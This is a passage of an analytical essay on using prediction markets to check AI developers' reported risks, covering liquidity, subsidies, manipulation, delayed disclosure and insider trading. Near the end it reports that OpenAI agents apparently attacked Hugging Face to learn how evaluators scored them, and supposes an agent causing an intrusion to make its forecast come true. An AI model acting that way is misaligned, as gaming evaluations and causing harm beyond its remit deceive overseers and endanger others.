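Many financial markets have natural hedgers, such as wheat farmers who sell their harvest in advance. They trade to get rid of a risk and will accept a small expected loss to do so. A contract on a billion-dollar cyberattack is a poor hedge for a hospital, which might lose $20 million in a smaller attack and collect nothing. Ordinary cyber insurance would pay for the hospital's own losses. The Sentinel essay suggests that groups that respond to catastrophes could be natural buyers. They could buy cover at, say, 5 cents on the dollar and have more money to respond with if a catastrophe happened. There are few such groups, and nobody has an equally obvious need to sell to them.

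Without hedgers, each trader's gain is another's loss, so anyone who receives an offer has reason to suspect that the other side knows more. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that, for this reason, rational people who have already shared their risks efficiently will not trade merely because some of them learn something new. People still trade in real markets because some do it for fun or out of overconfidence. Sports betting attracts many such people, but contracts on AI legislation would probably attract fewer because the subject is less entertaining.

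The same suspicion widens the spread. Suppose a dealer thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory has had a serious intrusion it has not yet disclosed. Suppose also that a tenth of the orders come from staff who know the truth, and the rest are purchases or sales at random. The chance that an order is a purchase is then 55% if the intrusion happened and 45% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the dealer breaks even by selling at 6.0 cents and buying at 4.1. If staff send half of the orders, the break-even prices are 13.6 and 1.7 cents. Outsiders who want to trade near 5 cents will stay away, which raises the staff's share of the orders and widens the spread again. The dealer may eventually stop trading.

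Dealers also bear risks they can't pass on. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that a dealer in event contracts has no underlying asset to hedge with before settlement, and that news can make the price jump. A dealer in options on a company's shares can offset most of the risk by trading the shares, but a dealer in contracts on an AI incident has nothing similar to trade.

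Fees matter less than these problems. Struct lists no fees on the safety-law contract, and still hardly anyone traded it. A fee would matter more on low-priced contracts, since half a cent is 1% of the price of a 50-cent contract but 25% of the price of a 2-cent one.

Kalshi has already tried something similar with Covid. When it opened in July 2021, it listed weekly contracts on cases and vaccination, the sort of questions experts had long wanted prediction markets on. According to Asterisk, volume averaged $8,000 per contract, and no hospital system or public health agency appears to have used the prices. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, a contract on German cases exceeding 35,000 traded at 3 cents, and it later paid out.

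Interest in a market can surge once its subject dominates the news. The Pew Research Center found that political contracts made up 90% of Kalshi's trading volume in October and November 2024. A serious AI incident would probably attract traders too, but any warning from their trades would come late. According to an article in Asterisk, there is evidence that these markets help people follow known risks, but none that they reveal new ones.

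### Money locked up until the deadline

A trader who expects to profit from a contract may still prefer a savings account. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 2% chance of happening within three years. Cash earns 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on collateral. To sell a contract at price *p*, a trader locks up 1 − *p*, which together with the buyer's *p* covers the possible $1 payout. The trader has a 98% chance of collecting that $1, so selling beats cash on average only if

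0.98 > (1 − *p*) × 1.04³

which means that *p* must exceed about 13 cents. Buying beats cash only below 1.8 cents (0.02 ÷ 1.04³). If a few enthusiasts push the price to 12 cents, nobody who believes the 2% has a reason to push it back, and any price between about 2 and 13 cents can persist.

These are the numbers in the running example, where the developer's figures implied a cap of 2% and the contract traded at 12 cents. If the contract ran for three years, the developer could reply that informed traders agree with the 2% but have better uses for their money. That reply fails for the example's one-year contract. A trader who believes the 2% earns more by selling that contract than by holding cash whenever the price is above 5.8 cents, and a 12-cent price can last only if potential sellers put the probability of the attack at 8.5% or more. An 8.5% probability still implies a minimum risk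 of 0.42%, four times the reported figure. Contracts for the check should therefore have short deadlines where possible.

Prices that are too high also last longer than prices that are too low. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives an example, drawn from earlier work by Werner Antweiler, of a contract priced around 20 cents. A trader who buys when the price is two cents too low earns 11.1%, but one who sells when it is two cents too high earns only 2.5%, because selling ties up about four times as much money.

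Interest on collateral solves much of this. Kalshi has paid it since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, at rates similar to those on savings accounts and short-term government debt. If the exchange pays the full 4%, the seller in the example gives up nothing by holding the contract, and selling is worthwhile at any price above 2 cents. If it pays 3%, the threshold is about 5 cents. Traders who expect 10% a year from shares would still want about 18 cents, compared with 26 cents without interest. The platforms calculate interest on a position's current market value, so a trader whose position loses value also earns less interest.

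Because the payments are so recent, Maresca tested them on simulated traders run by language models. Without interest, the traders put 75% of their wealth into a market lasting four days and 17% into one lasting two years. With interest, they put 62% into the two-year market, and about 83% of the loss of accuracy disappeared. Even without interest, the long deadline had shifted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found on Intrade. Locking up money may explain little of the bias in real markets, or language models told to have a certain appetite for risk may not behave like people with savings. The effect on participation is easier to believe because it follows from the arithmetic.

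### What a subsidy would buy

A sponsor can guarantee that traders always have someone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule does this by replacing the dealer with a formula. Let *q*₁ be the number of contracts that traders have bought on the event happening, and *q*₂ the number on it not happening. The formula is

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

and anyone who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of the next contract on the event is

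e^(*q*₁/*b*) ÷ (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

which starts at 50 cents when both quantities are zero. The sponsor chooses *b*. A larger *b* means that each purchase moves the price less.

The sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2 on a two-outcome contract. *C* starts at *b* ln 2. If traders buy so many contracts on the event that its price approaches $1, *C* approaches *q*₁, so they have paid about *q*₁ − *b* ln 2. If the event happens, the sponsor owes them *q*₁ and loses about *b* ln 2. With *n* outcomes the limit is *b* ln *n*, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. A sponsor willing to lose $1 million on a two-outcome contract can set *b* at about 1.44 million (1,000,000 ÷ 0.693).

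That buys a lot of liquidity for an AI contract. Raising the price from 12 to 13 cents would cost a trader about $16,500, more than all the offers waiting on the safety-law contract in June. An analyst who discovers that a risk is 5% when the price is 2 cents could expect to make about $23,000 by correcting the price, enough to pay for a few weeks of research.

But opening at 50 cents wastes money when everyone knows the event is unlikely. If the true chance is 2%, the first trader can push the price down to 2 cents and expect to make about $860,000 using only what everyone already knew. Once the outcome is clear and traders have pushed the price close to zero or $1, the sponsor will have lost nearly the full $1 million either way. A hundred such questions would cost close to $100 million.

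The same formula can open at 2 cents instead. If 2% is the right probability and *b* stays at 1.44 million, the sponsor's expected loss falls to about $141,000 per question, or $14 million for a hundred. But the maximum loss rises to $5.6 million on any event that happens. Keeping the maximum at $1 million means cutting *b* to about 256,000, which reduces the expected loss to $25,000 and the analyst's expected reward from $23,000 to about $4,200. A foundation that can absorb an occasional large payout would get more research for its money by keeping *b* at 1.44 million.

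Even with a scoring rule, traders' money is tied up until the contract settles. With *b* at 1.44 million, a trader who wanted to push a three-year contract from 12 cents to 2 would have to put in about $2.6 million for an expected profit of $100,000. That is a 4% return over three years, while cash would earn 12%. The sponsor would therefore also have to pay interest on the money traders put in.

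A sponsor also couldn't simply use a scoring rule on one of the big exchanges. Polymarket and Kalshi both use order books, in which people post offers and others accept them, though Polymarket began with an automated market maker. A sponsor would have to post offers itself or pay dealers to do so. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites two existing Kalshi programmes, one for market makers and one that rewards people for supplying liquidity. A subsidy could perhaps go through something similar. But dealers in an order book can change or cancel their offers when news arrives, as *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes. After a rumour of a break-in at a laboratory, paid dealers might withdraw just when a regulator most wanted a price, whereas a scoring rule would keep providing one.

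It is also uncertain how much a subsidy would improve accuracy. An analysis in Asterisk found that contracts with more volume were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship for shorter ones. Le, by contrast, found that large political trades on Kalshi were less well calibrated than small ones. The heavily traded contracts in the 90-day group may also have attracted volume because they were easier to research, in which case a subsidy would not reproduce the effect.

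### Who might pay

A regulator would have the best reason to pay, because it would use the prices. But even $14 million could be hard to defend in a public budget, because much of it would go to people who won their bets. A foundation could act sooner and without legislation. If it had already campaigned on AI risk, however, developers would say it had chosen its questions to alarm people, so it would be better for someone else to write the contracts.

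Developers can most easily afford the full $100 million. Polymarket reports Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so $100 million is roughly 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue. Fradkin and colleagues already want AI companies to fund liquidity, but a company that pays voluntarily can stop funding any contract that embarrasses it. A compulsory levy paid into a fund outside the developers' control would prevent that.

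The exchanges could contribute too. A charge of one cent per $100 traded on Kalshi in the third quarter would have raised about $14 million, the expected cost of a hundred questions opened at 2 cents. Football bettors would be helping to fund forecasts of AI incidents, but the charge is so small that they would probably not notice it.

### AI traders

Part of the difficulty is that researching a contract costs more than a trader can earn in a small market. Someone who accepted every offer on the safety-law contract could have traded only $13,492, and even a 10% profit on that would not cover a few days of an analyst's time. Following hundreds of such contracts might be worthwhile with an AI agent that could read the same legislative bills for a few dollars.

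Some evidence is encouraging. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value for all three model families tested. However, the gap between price and value was visible to the models, whereas the hard part of trading on an AI incident is working out what the contract is worth.

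The agents have done worse on data from real markets. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays past prediction-market trading with realistic fees. In that test, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano traded heavily and lost 2.8% of its money, while a simple rule based on recent price swings made 1.7%. That model was small and cheap even when it came out in 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current models. Asterisk's author, who has an interest in the result because they run an AI forecasting company, reports that the company's agents beat most human traders in a play-money market in 2024, using models that now look primitive.

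Better models would not necessarily supply independent opinions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents traded on 50 questions under a scoring rule with *b* set at 100, which limits the sponsor's loss to $69 per question. The agents tended to all get a question right or all get it wrong, far more often than independent traders would. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the usual correction would make ten agents worth fewer than two independent forecasters. A market full of them could have a narrow spread and high volume even though its price reflected little more than one model's opinion.

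Lock-up would also deter AI traders, as it did in Maresca's simulation. Many of the agents would presumably run on models from the developers whose risk reports the market is meant to check. If Claude tended to underestimate the danger it poses, a thousand agents built on it would make the same mistake, and their trades would pull the price towards Anthropic's view.

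## Could a developer rig the price or the event?

A developer that dislikes what a market implies about its systems could trade to move the price away from its own estimate of the event's probability, which is price manipulation. It could also cause, prevent or conceal the event so that the contract settles the way it wants, which is outcome manipulation. Other traders can reverse price manipulation by betting against it, but this doesn't work against outcome manipulation, because the contract pays out on the rigged outcome.

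### What it costs to push a price down

Suppose the contract on a billion-dollar cyberattack trades at 10 cents, and a market scoring rule with *b* at 1.44 million sets the price. If such an attack has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is at least 0.5%, five times the 0.1% that the developer reports. At 2 cents, the minimum would be 0.1%, the same as the developer's figure.

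To push the price down, the developer buys contracts that pay $1 if the attack doesn't happen. Moving the price from 10 cents to 2 costs

*b* × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.02) ≈ $2.3 million

and buys about 2.44 million contracts. If the attack really is 10% likely and nobody trades back, those contracts will pay an average of about $2.2 million, so the expected loss is only about $0.12 million. Nine times out of ten the developer would even make money, because without an attack it collects $2.44 million and keeps a profit of about $123,000. If the attack happens, it loses the whole $2.3 million.

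The expected loss is small for a large developer, at about a minute of Anthropic's revenue. If a lower price had one chance in a thousand of preventing a 1% fall in the company's $1.5 trillion value, it would be worth $15 million to shareholders, more than a hundred times the expected loss. The sponsor could make manipulation more expensive by raising *b*, but the sponsor's own maximum loss would rise in proportion. If the contract opened at 50 cents, the sponsor would have to risk about $120 million on that one question to raise the developer's expected loss to $15 million.

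A smaller price change costs far less. If a regulator audits any developer whose contract trades above 10 cents, a developer at 12 cents only has to push the price down to 9.9 cents. That takes about $280,000 in cash, with an expected loss of about $3,400. Developers just above a fixed trigger can therefore avoid it cheaply.

The main protection against a rigged price is that other traders can move it back. A trader who believes the event has a 10% chance of happening can return the price from 2 cents to 10 for about $123,000, and can expect a payout of twice that. If someone did this every day for a month, the developer would have to stake about $70 million to keep pushing the price back down, and could expect to lose $3.6 million.

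A campaign group, or an investor who had bet against the developer's shares, could raise the price from 2 cents to 12 for about $155,000. Traders who reversed this would tie up $2.6 million for an expected profit of only $100,000. False alarms are therefore cheaper to create and harder to remove than false reassurance, and a developer that blames a high price on manipulation will sometimes be right.

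### Do other traders push back?

Some economists argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a market in which one trader wants the price to be near a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know what it is likely to be and adjust for it, so the manipulator's average bias doesn't affect the price. Informed traders can profit from the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading, which encourages more people to become informed.

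A developer's aim is easier to guess, since it nearly always wants a lower price. In the model, traders can allow for a predictable bias, but such a bias does little to improve accuracy, because accuracy improves when traders are uncertain about the manipulator's target. Traders also have to judge the bias correctly. If they expect a developer to have pushed the price down by five cents when it has done nothing, their correction will make the price five cents too high.

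A laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006 supports the optimistic view that a market can stay accurate when some traders try to manipulate the price. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they could work out the true value. In some rounds, the experimenters gave certain traders an extra reward for a higher price. Those traders bid more, but the others changed the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market price remained as accurate as before. Traders in a real AI market, however, may never have enough information between them to identify the true value.

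Manipulators of real election markets have also had little lasting success. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined two sudden falls in the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports. On 15 October 2004, a single trader drove the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within a few more minutes, the remaining drop was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point fall in September.

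Rhode and Strumpf also collected 3,701 betting odds from New York elections between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and accused each other of rigging the odds. After the alleged rigging, prices returned close to their earlier level within days. In 2000 they tried to move prices themselves, placing random bets worth about 2% of all trading in the Iowa Electronic Markets' presidential contracts. Those prices usually recovered within hours.

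But a manipulator may benefit from even a brief drop in price. The October attack on Bush's price cost about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000. A developer could push a price down on the morning of a hearing and quote the lower price that afternoon. A regulator can guard against this by using a monthly average, though the average will respond more slowly to real news.

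The largest field experiment gives more reason to worry. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to one of three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group and down by five in another, and left the third alone. This opened a gap of ten points between the first two groups, which then closed slowly:

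| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Each push had cost at most $2 worth of Manifold's play money at the exchange rate of the time, and users could convert that money into charitable donations but not into cash. To test whether cash mattered, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency traders could redeem for dollars, using four-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. Prices seemed to recover somewhat faster, but the gap persisted on every day they recorded.

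The election markets probably recovered faster because traders had other evidence about the candidates and because some of the attacks were blatant. A fall of 44 points in three minutes looks like a mistake or a trick, whereas traders could take a five-point fall for a response to news. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push lasts longer if traders treat the price itself as evidence. Consistent with this, 47% of the push in their experiment disappeared within a week where Metaculus had a public forecast on the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere, although the difference was only weakly significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster.

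A contract on an AI incident would often have few traders and no forecast outside the market except the developer's own statements. Suppose a developer pushed the cyberattack contract from 12 cents to 7. If the effect faded as it did on Manifold, the price would still be only about 9.2 cents two months later, and the minimum risk it implies would be 0.46% instead of 0.6%. One push would therefore hide some of the gap between that minimum and the developer's reported risk, but Rasooly and Rozzi think a manipulator could do better with repeated bets of varying size.

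### How much of the market a manipulator needs

The amount of money on the other side matters too. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader, a "whale", who always overvalued the contract by ten cents. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their mathematical analysis gives a simple rule for the size of the error once the price settles:

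error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation

The whale moves the price by four cents if it has 40% of the money and its valuation is off by ten cents. A developer pushing down a low price has less room, because no valuation can fall below zero. If the attack is 10% likely and the developer trades as though it were impossible, the developer's valuation is ten cents too low, and the developer would need 80% of the money to bring the price down to 2 cents.

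Rigging the price would be extremely expensive in a market on a presidential election, but not in one as small as the market on an American AI safety law. If all the other traders in such a small market had $100,000 in it between them, a developer would need to put in $400,000 to hold 80% of the money.

The simulation may also make markets look more resistant to manipulation than they are. Its traders receive new, fairly accurate information about the truth at every step, whereas traders betting on AI incidents may wait months for any information. When Smart and colleagues let traders copy the market price, a little copying hardly affected the recovery, but traders who relied on the price alone slowed the recovery and caused oscillations. Well-informed traders typically earned more when a whale was present, which supports Hanson and Oprea.

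Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on trade size, or on each trader's total budget where an exchange can enforce them. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with such limits. PredictIt, for example, capped each trader at $3,500 per market as of 2025, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

Under a $3,500 cap, the developer would need more than 650 accounts to push the cyberattack contract from 10 cents to 2 cents. Its employees and investors might open some of these accounts without being asked, because they also gain from a higher share price. The cap also restricts people who correct prices. In the scoring-rule market, an analyst who corrected a price from 2 cents to 5 cents could expect to earn about $4,800, down from about $23,000 without the cap.

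An exchange could instead publish the names of large traders. Around 1900, New York newspapers regularly printed the names and stakes of people who bet on elections, so readers could see when a party official was backing the party's own candidate. But someone with damaging knowledge about a developer may refuse to bet under their own name. Knowing who placed a large bet also isn't enough to tell whether it was manipulation. In 2024 Polymarket identified a French national behind a $45 million bet on Donald Trump, which temporarily raised the price of a Trump win. Trump won, so the bettor may have forecast the election better than other traders.

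Even unsuccessful manipulation can make a market less useful. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants playing managers could use market prices to help them choose a policy. They relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation alone also led them to choose worse policies. A developer could therefore weaken the check without trading, by persuading the regulator that activists had rigged the price.

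### When traders control the event

A trader who has bet on an event has a reason to affect it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) considers employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project on time. Those who bet on success work to bring it about, and those who bet on failure work against it. Their efforts partly cancel out, and the cancelled effort is wasted, but usually one side has more effect.

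In their example with two equally cautious traders, the traders' combined efforts make an event more likely whenever its price is below 50 cents. Suppose an optimist puts an incident at 20% and a pessimist at 5%, and either can shift the odds by about a tenth. By their own estimates, the optimist can raise the probability by about 1.6 percentage points, while the pessimist can lower it by only about half a point, so the optimist has more to gain and tries harder.

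This would be alarming for contracts on AI incidents, nearly all of which would trade below 50 cents. However, the model assumes that causing an event is as difficult and risky for a trader as preventing it. An engineer who causes a break-in risks prison, while one who leaves a suspicious log unread may risk very little. Manipulation within an AI company could therefore easily lead to fewer reported incidents rather than more.

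Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, ask when prices remain informative despite such temptations. Their model has two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold some private information and jointly decide the outcome. Alice trades first, in a scoring-rule market that opens at 50 cents. Bob may or may not trade after her. Both then "vote" for or against the outcome, and the contract pays $1 if both vote for it, 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote against. A vote stands for anything a person does to decide an event, such as finishing a piece of work on time. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly.

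If Alice has pushed the price up, she profits from a high payout, so she votes for one regardless of what she believes. Under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, if she has left the price below 80 cents, Bob earns most by pushing it to $1 and voting with her. If she has pushed it above 80 cents, agreeing would earn him too little, so he pushes it back to 50 cents and votes against her. If Alice expects Bob to trade, she therefore stops at 80 cents, and they share the profit.

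Chakraborty and Das calculate in *Trading On A Rigged Game* that Alice gets about 68% of the profit and Bob 32%. If a sponsor had put up $1 million, Alice would take about $678,000 and Bob $322,000. The sponsor would learn almost nothing from Alice's price about what either of them privately knew.

If Bob will probably stay out of the market, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price becomes a real forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, this requires at least an 80% chance that Bob stays out, and in one example it requires 96%. This supports banning anyone who can affect an AI incident from trading on it, and it suggests that a ban most people obey may not be enough. Even when the price is informative, Alice still votes for her own profit, so the forecast can be accurate even though the market has changed the outcome.

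### Paying forecasters without rewarding harm

A sponsor could instead try to design payments under which nobody gains by causing harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied this problem, with terrorism and the sabotage of a company's product as examples. The following formula, in which *r* is a forecaster's stated probability of an incident, has the property they wanted:

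payment if there is no incident = $1,000 × (2 − *r*²)

payment if there is an incident = $1,000 × (2*r* − *r*²)

Forecasters maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they believe. The payments also make causing an incident less profitable than preventing it. Someone who plans to cause an incident and forecasts it with certainty earns $1,000, while someone who prevents it and forecasts 0% earns $2,000.

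Paying many people is expensive. A market scoring rule keeps the total affordable, however many people trade, by paying each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. If the sponsor used the formula above in that way, someone who raised the forecast from 10% to 100% would earn $810 if an incident followed, which is $1,000 minus the $190 due on the earlier forecast. That profit would again reward sabotage. To avoid this, the sponsor can pay everyone in full, but 100 forecasters could then cost up to $200,000. Shi and colleagues proved that such overpayment is unavoidable in general. With *n* participants, any mechanism that never rewards harmful acts can cost on the order of *n* times as much as one that sometimes does.

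The formula has another drawback when the forecasters work for the developer. Someone who forecasts 10% receives $1,990 if no incident comes to light and $190 if one does. The $1,800 difference discourages employees from causing an incident, but it also rewards them for concealing one. The sponsor could limit the scheme to people who can't conceal incidents, but such people usually know less.

### Delayed incident reports

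Delaying confirmation is probably the easiest way for a developer to rig an event. If a contract pays only when the developer confirms an incident by 30 June, a developer that finds one on 20 June can wait until July. A developer that has pushed the price down has a further reason to wait, because it holds contracts that pay only if no confirmation arrives by then. In the scoring-rule example, $2.44 million would depend on when the developer confirmed the incident.

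A later deadline for confirmation, as in the second draft contract on unauthorised entry, is meant to stop developers from hiding risk. It removes the benefit of a short delay, but it also locks up traders' money for longer, so prices can overstate the risk by more. If traders agree that an event is 2% likely, cash earns 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, adding six months to a one-year contract raises the highest price that can persist from 5.8 cents to about 7.6 cents.

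A later deadline doesn't help if the developer never discloses the incident. Outsiders would also struggle to tell concealment from an honest failure to notice. Independent evaluators inside the company could confirm incidents, but they would need broad access to its logs and funding from someone other than the developer. Banning the developer and its staff from trading would stop them from profiting from a delay, but the developer would still want a clean record, which was probably the stronger motive.

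### Withheld threshold declarations

If a contract depends on a developer declaring that a model has reached a dangerous capability, the developer can delay the decisive test. It can also apply stricter safeguards without deciding whether the model needs them. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025, though it may well have been the responsible choice.

The remedy is to settle the market using an independent evaluator's measurement. This moves control of the outcome from the developer to the evaluator, so the evaluator must also stay out of the market. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell 11 minutes short of five hours. An evaluator who had bet on a five-hour threshold could have changed the result by choosing a few different tasks, without arousing suspicion.

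Developers could also give an evaluator a weakened version of a model or refuse to supply the model at all. A contract that pays nothing after a refusal would reward the developer for refusing, while one that pays in full would treat every refusal as proof of danger. A better design would refund traders after a refusal and offer a separate contract on whether the developer will cooperate, although the capability contract's price would then apply only to developers willing to be tested. Governments could require the test instead, but they would need new legislation and a public laboratory able to run it.

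### Release dates

A release date is easy to manipulate without being caught, because software is often late for innocent reasons. Chakraborty and Das mention product releases as a case where the people with the best information also control the result. If a contract on a new model's release expires on 31 December, an engineer who has bet against the release may be able to delay it past that date by finding one more bug. The developer may also have a reason to wait, since contracts that expired on 31 December would not cover a risk assessment published with the model on 2 January.

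A trading ban deals with the engineer in this case, with modest drawbacks. The exchange would need a list of everyone who could affect the release, and would have to check traders' identities against it and look for people who might trade on their behalf. Contractors and suppliers can also delay a release, so a strict ban would cover far more people than the team that decides the date. The market price would then no longer reflect what those people know about the schedule.

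A contract's payout could also fall gradually as the release gets later, instead of all at once. Suppose it pays $1 for a release on 1 January, falling evenly to zero by 31 December. A two-day delay then costs a holder about half a cent per contract, which is rarely enough to justify releasing with a bug. However, the price could no longer be read as a probability. A price of 30 cents could mean a 30% chance of a release in early January or a near-certain release in mid-September, and a regulator would need other contracts to distinguish them.

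### Provoked incidents

The most dangerous way to rig a contract is to cause an incident. Someone who had bet on an intrusion like those Anthropic disclosed could deliberately make the same set-up mistake. The draft contract on unauthorised entry excludes entry that a person intended, but the exchange would have to prove intent, and a competent saboteur would make the sabotage look like carelessness.

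A large subsidy makes this worse. In a contract that opens at 2 cents with *b* set to 1.44 million, someone who could make the incident certain could collect almost all of the sponsor's $5.6 million maximum loss by buying until the price neared $1. The honest analyst can expect to make only $23,000. Raising *b* increases both rewards in the same proportion, so the saboteur's reward stays about 240 times as large.

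If the exchange capped each trader's stake at $3,500, a saboteur could still make about $160,000, because at 2 cents that stake buys about 165,000 contracts in that market. The exchange should therefore cap the payout. With a limit of 3,500 contracts per trader, a saboteur could make just over $3,400, which few people would risk prison for. But the analyst who knows that the risk is 5% could expect to make only about $100, which is too little to pay for the research. The exchange could exempt vetted analysts who have no access to any developer's systems, but fewer people would then be able to trade large amounts.

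People who can damage an AI company can already profit by betting against its shares, but event contracts offer a larger payoff for the same stake. With $3,500, a short sale earns $350 if the shares fall by a tenth, whereas the same sum in a 2-cent contract could earn $160,000. Stock options would narrow the difference, but their price depends on how investors react to the incident, while the event contract pays in full as soon as someone confirms the incident.

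AI agents may need a separate ban on trading on events that they can affect. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to learn how evaluators were scoring them. An agent with a trading account and access to a company's computers could find that causing an intrusion was the surest way to make its forecast correct. The ban would reduce the market's accuracy only slightly, because agents without such access could still trade.

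Sponsors can also choose events that no single person could easily cause. One careless tester might cause an unauthorised entry during an evaluation, but few people could cause a billion dollars of damage, and those who could would make more money by using that ability in other ways than by winning a capped bet. Such events are much rarer, though, so the sponsor would wait longer to learn whether the prices had been right.

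## Does trading by laboratory insiders help or harm the check?

A developer's own staff are most likely to know whether it reports risk honestly. Suppose an engineer has seen evidence of an intrusion that the company hasn't disclosed, while a contract on such an intrusion trades at 5 cents. Buying the contract would push its price towards the truth. But the engineer would be trading on inside information, which is material, non-public knowledge that a trader holds through a job or another position of trust. US law, the large exchanges and at least some AI companies forbid such trading, so the check has to work without trades from the people who know most.

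### The case for letting insiders trade

Robin Hanson, the economist behind the market scoring rule, would let insiders trade. *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his reason: "The purpose of the market is to inform decisions." Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but thinks the law goes too far when it makes everyone who has promised to keep a secret liable for trading on it. Journalists are allowed to look for information that organisations want to hide, and he sees no reason to treat traders differently. By his logic, a law that stops government employees from trading should also stop them from talking to reporters.

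The comparison is imperfect because a reporter can check a source's story, leave out details that would help an attacker, and explain what happened. When a price jumps from 5 cents to 40, the public gets no explanation, and the cause may be a false rumour.

Thomas Peterffy, founder of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, goes further than Hanson. He wants insider trading allowed in every market because he thinks prices would become accurate sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Thomas Peterffy Says There Should Be No Bans on Insider Trading* (2026).

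Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue more narrowly that event contracts should not be regulated like stocks. When insiders drive ordinary investors out of the stock market, companies find it more expensive to raise money. No company raises money through event contracts, and a ban on informed trading would damage their main social benefit, the information in their prices. Macey and Enriques would still punish employees who break a promise of confidentiality. Under their approach, an outside researcher who works out from public evidence that a model is dangerous could trade on that conclusion, but a laboratory engineer who had promised confidentiality could not trade on what the laboratory knows.

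Most markets would lose little accuracy by excluding insiders. Macey and Enriques cite Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who studied every transaction on Polymarket and attributed the accuracy of its prices to about 3% of accounts. These traders were active in 78 markets on average and seemed to succeed by analysing public information well. Only 967 of roughly 1.72 million accounts looked like probable insiders, and they accounted for 0.2% of trading volume. But the researchers identified them partly by their implausibly good track records, so they could have missed an insider who knew one secret and bet once.

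Excluding insiders may weaken markets on AI incidents, and therefore the check on developers, more than it would weaken most prediction markets. A skilled outsider can study polls before an election but has little evidence about an intrusion that a company has kept quiet.

### The trades on record

In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces part of the report, including an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (pseudonymous accounts on Polymarket) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on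 the correct outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return and made more than $16,000.

The Information found a smaller case in December 2025, when four accounts made a combined profit of over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. None of this proves that the account holders worked at OpenAI, since enthusiasts following public hints can also open new accounts and time their bets well.

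The case against a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, is more detailed, though still only an allegation. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that Spagnuolo used confidential data on Google searches to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on which names would appear in Google's annual list of top searches. Fortune (2026) reports that Spagnuolo bet on the singer D4vd to come first when the market price implied a chance near zero. Google said the engineer had found the data with a tool available to all employees, according to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). If so, a very large number of people could have made the same trades.

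It is unclear how common such trading is. Hong (2026), in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*, reports a study by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir in which suspicious Polymarket bets won nearly 70% of the time and made $143 million. A high win rate suggests inside information only if it exceeds the rate implied by the bets' prices, since a bet on a 90-cent favourite should win nine times in ten. Macey and Enriques report that the flagged bets were on the winning side 75.03% of the time, compared with the 74.35% their prices implied. The most suspicious bets did much better than their prices implied, and the rest did worse. Even the most suspicious bets may include some made by skilled or lucky traders as well as insiders.

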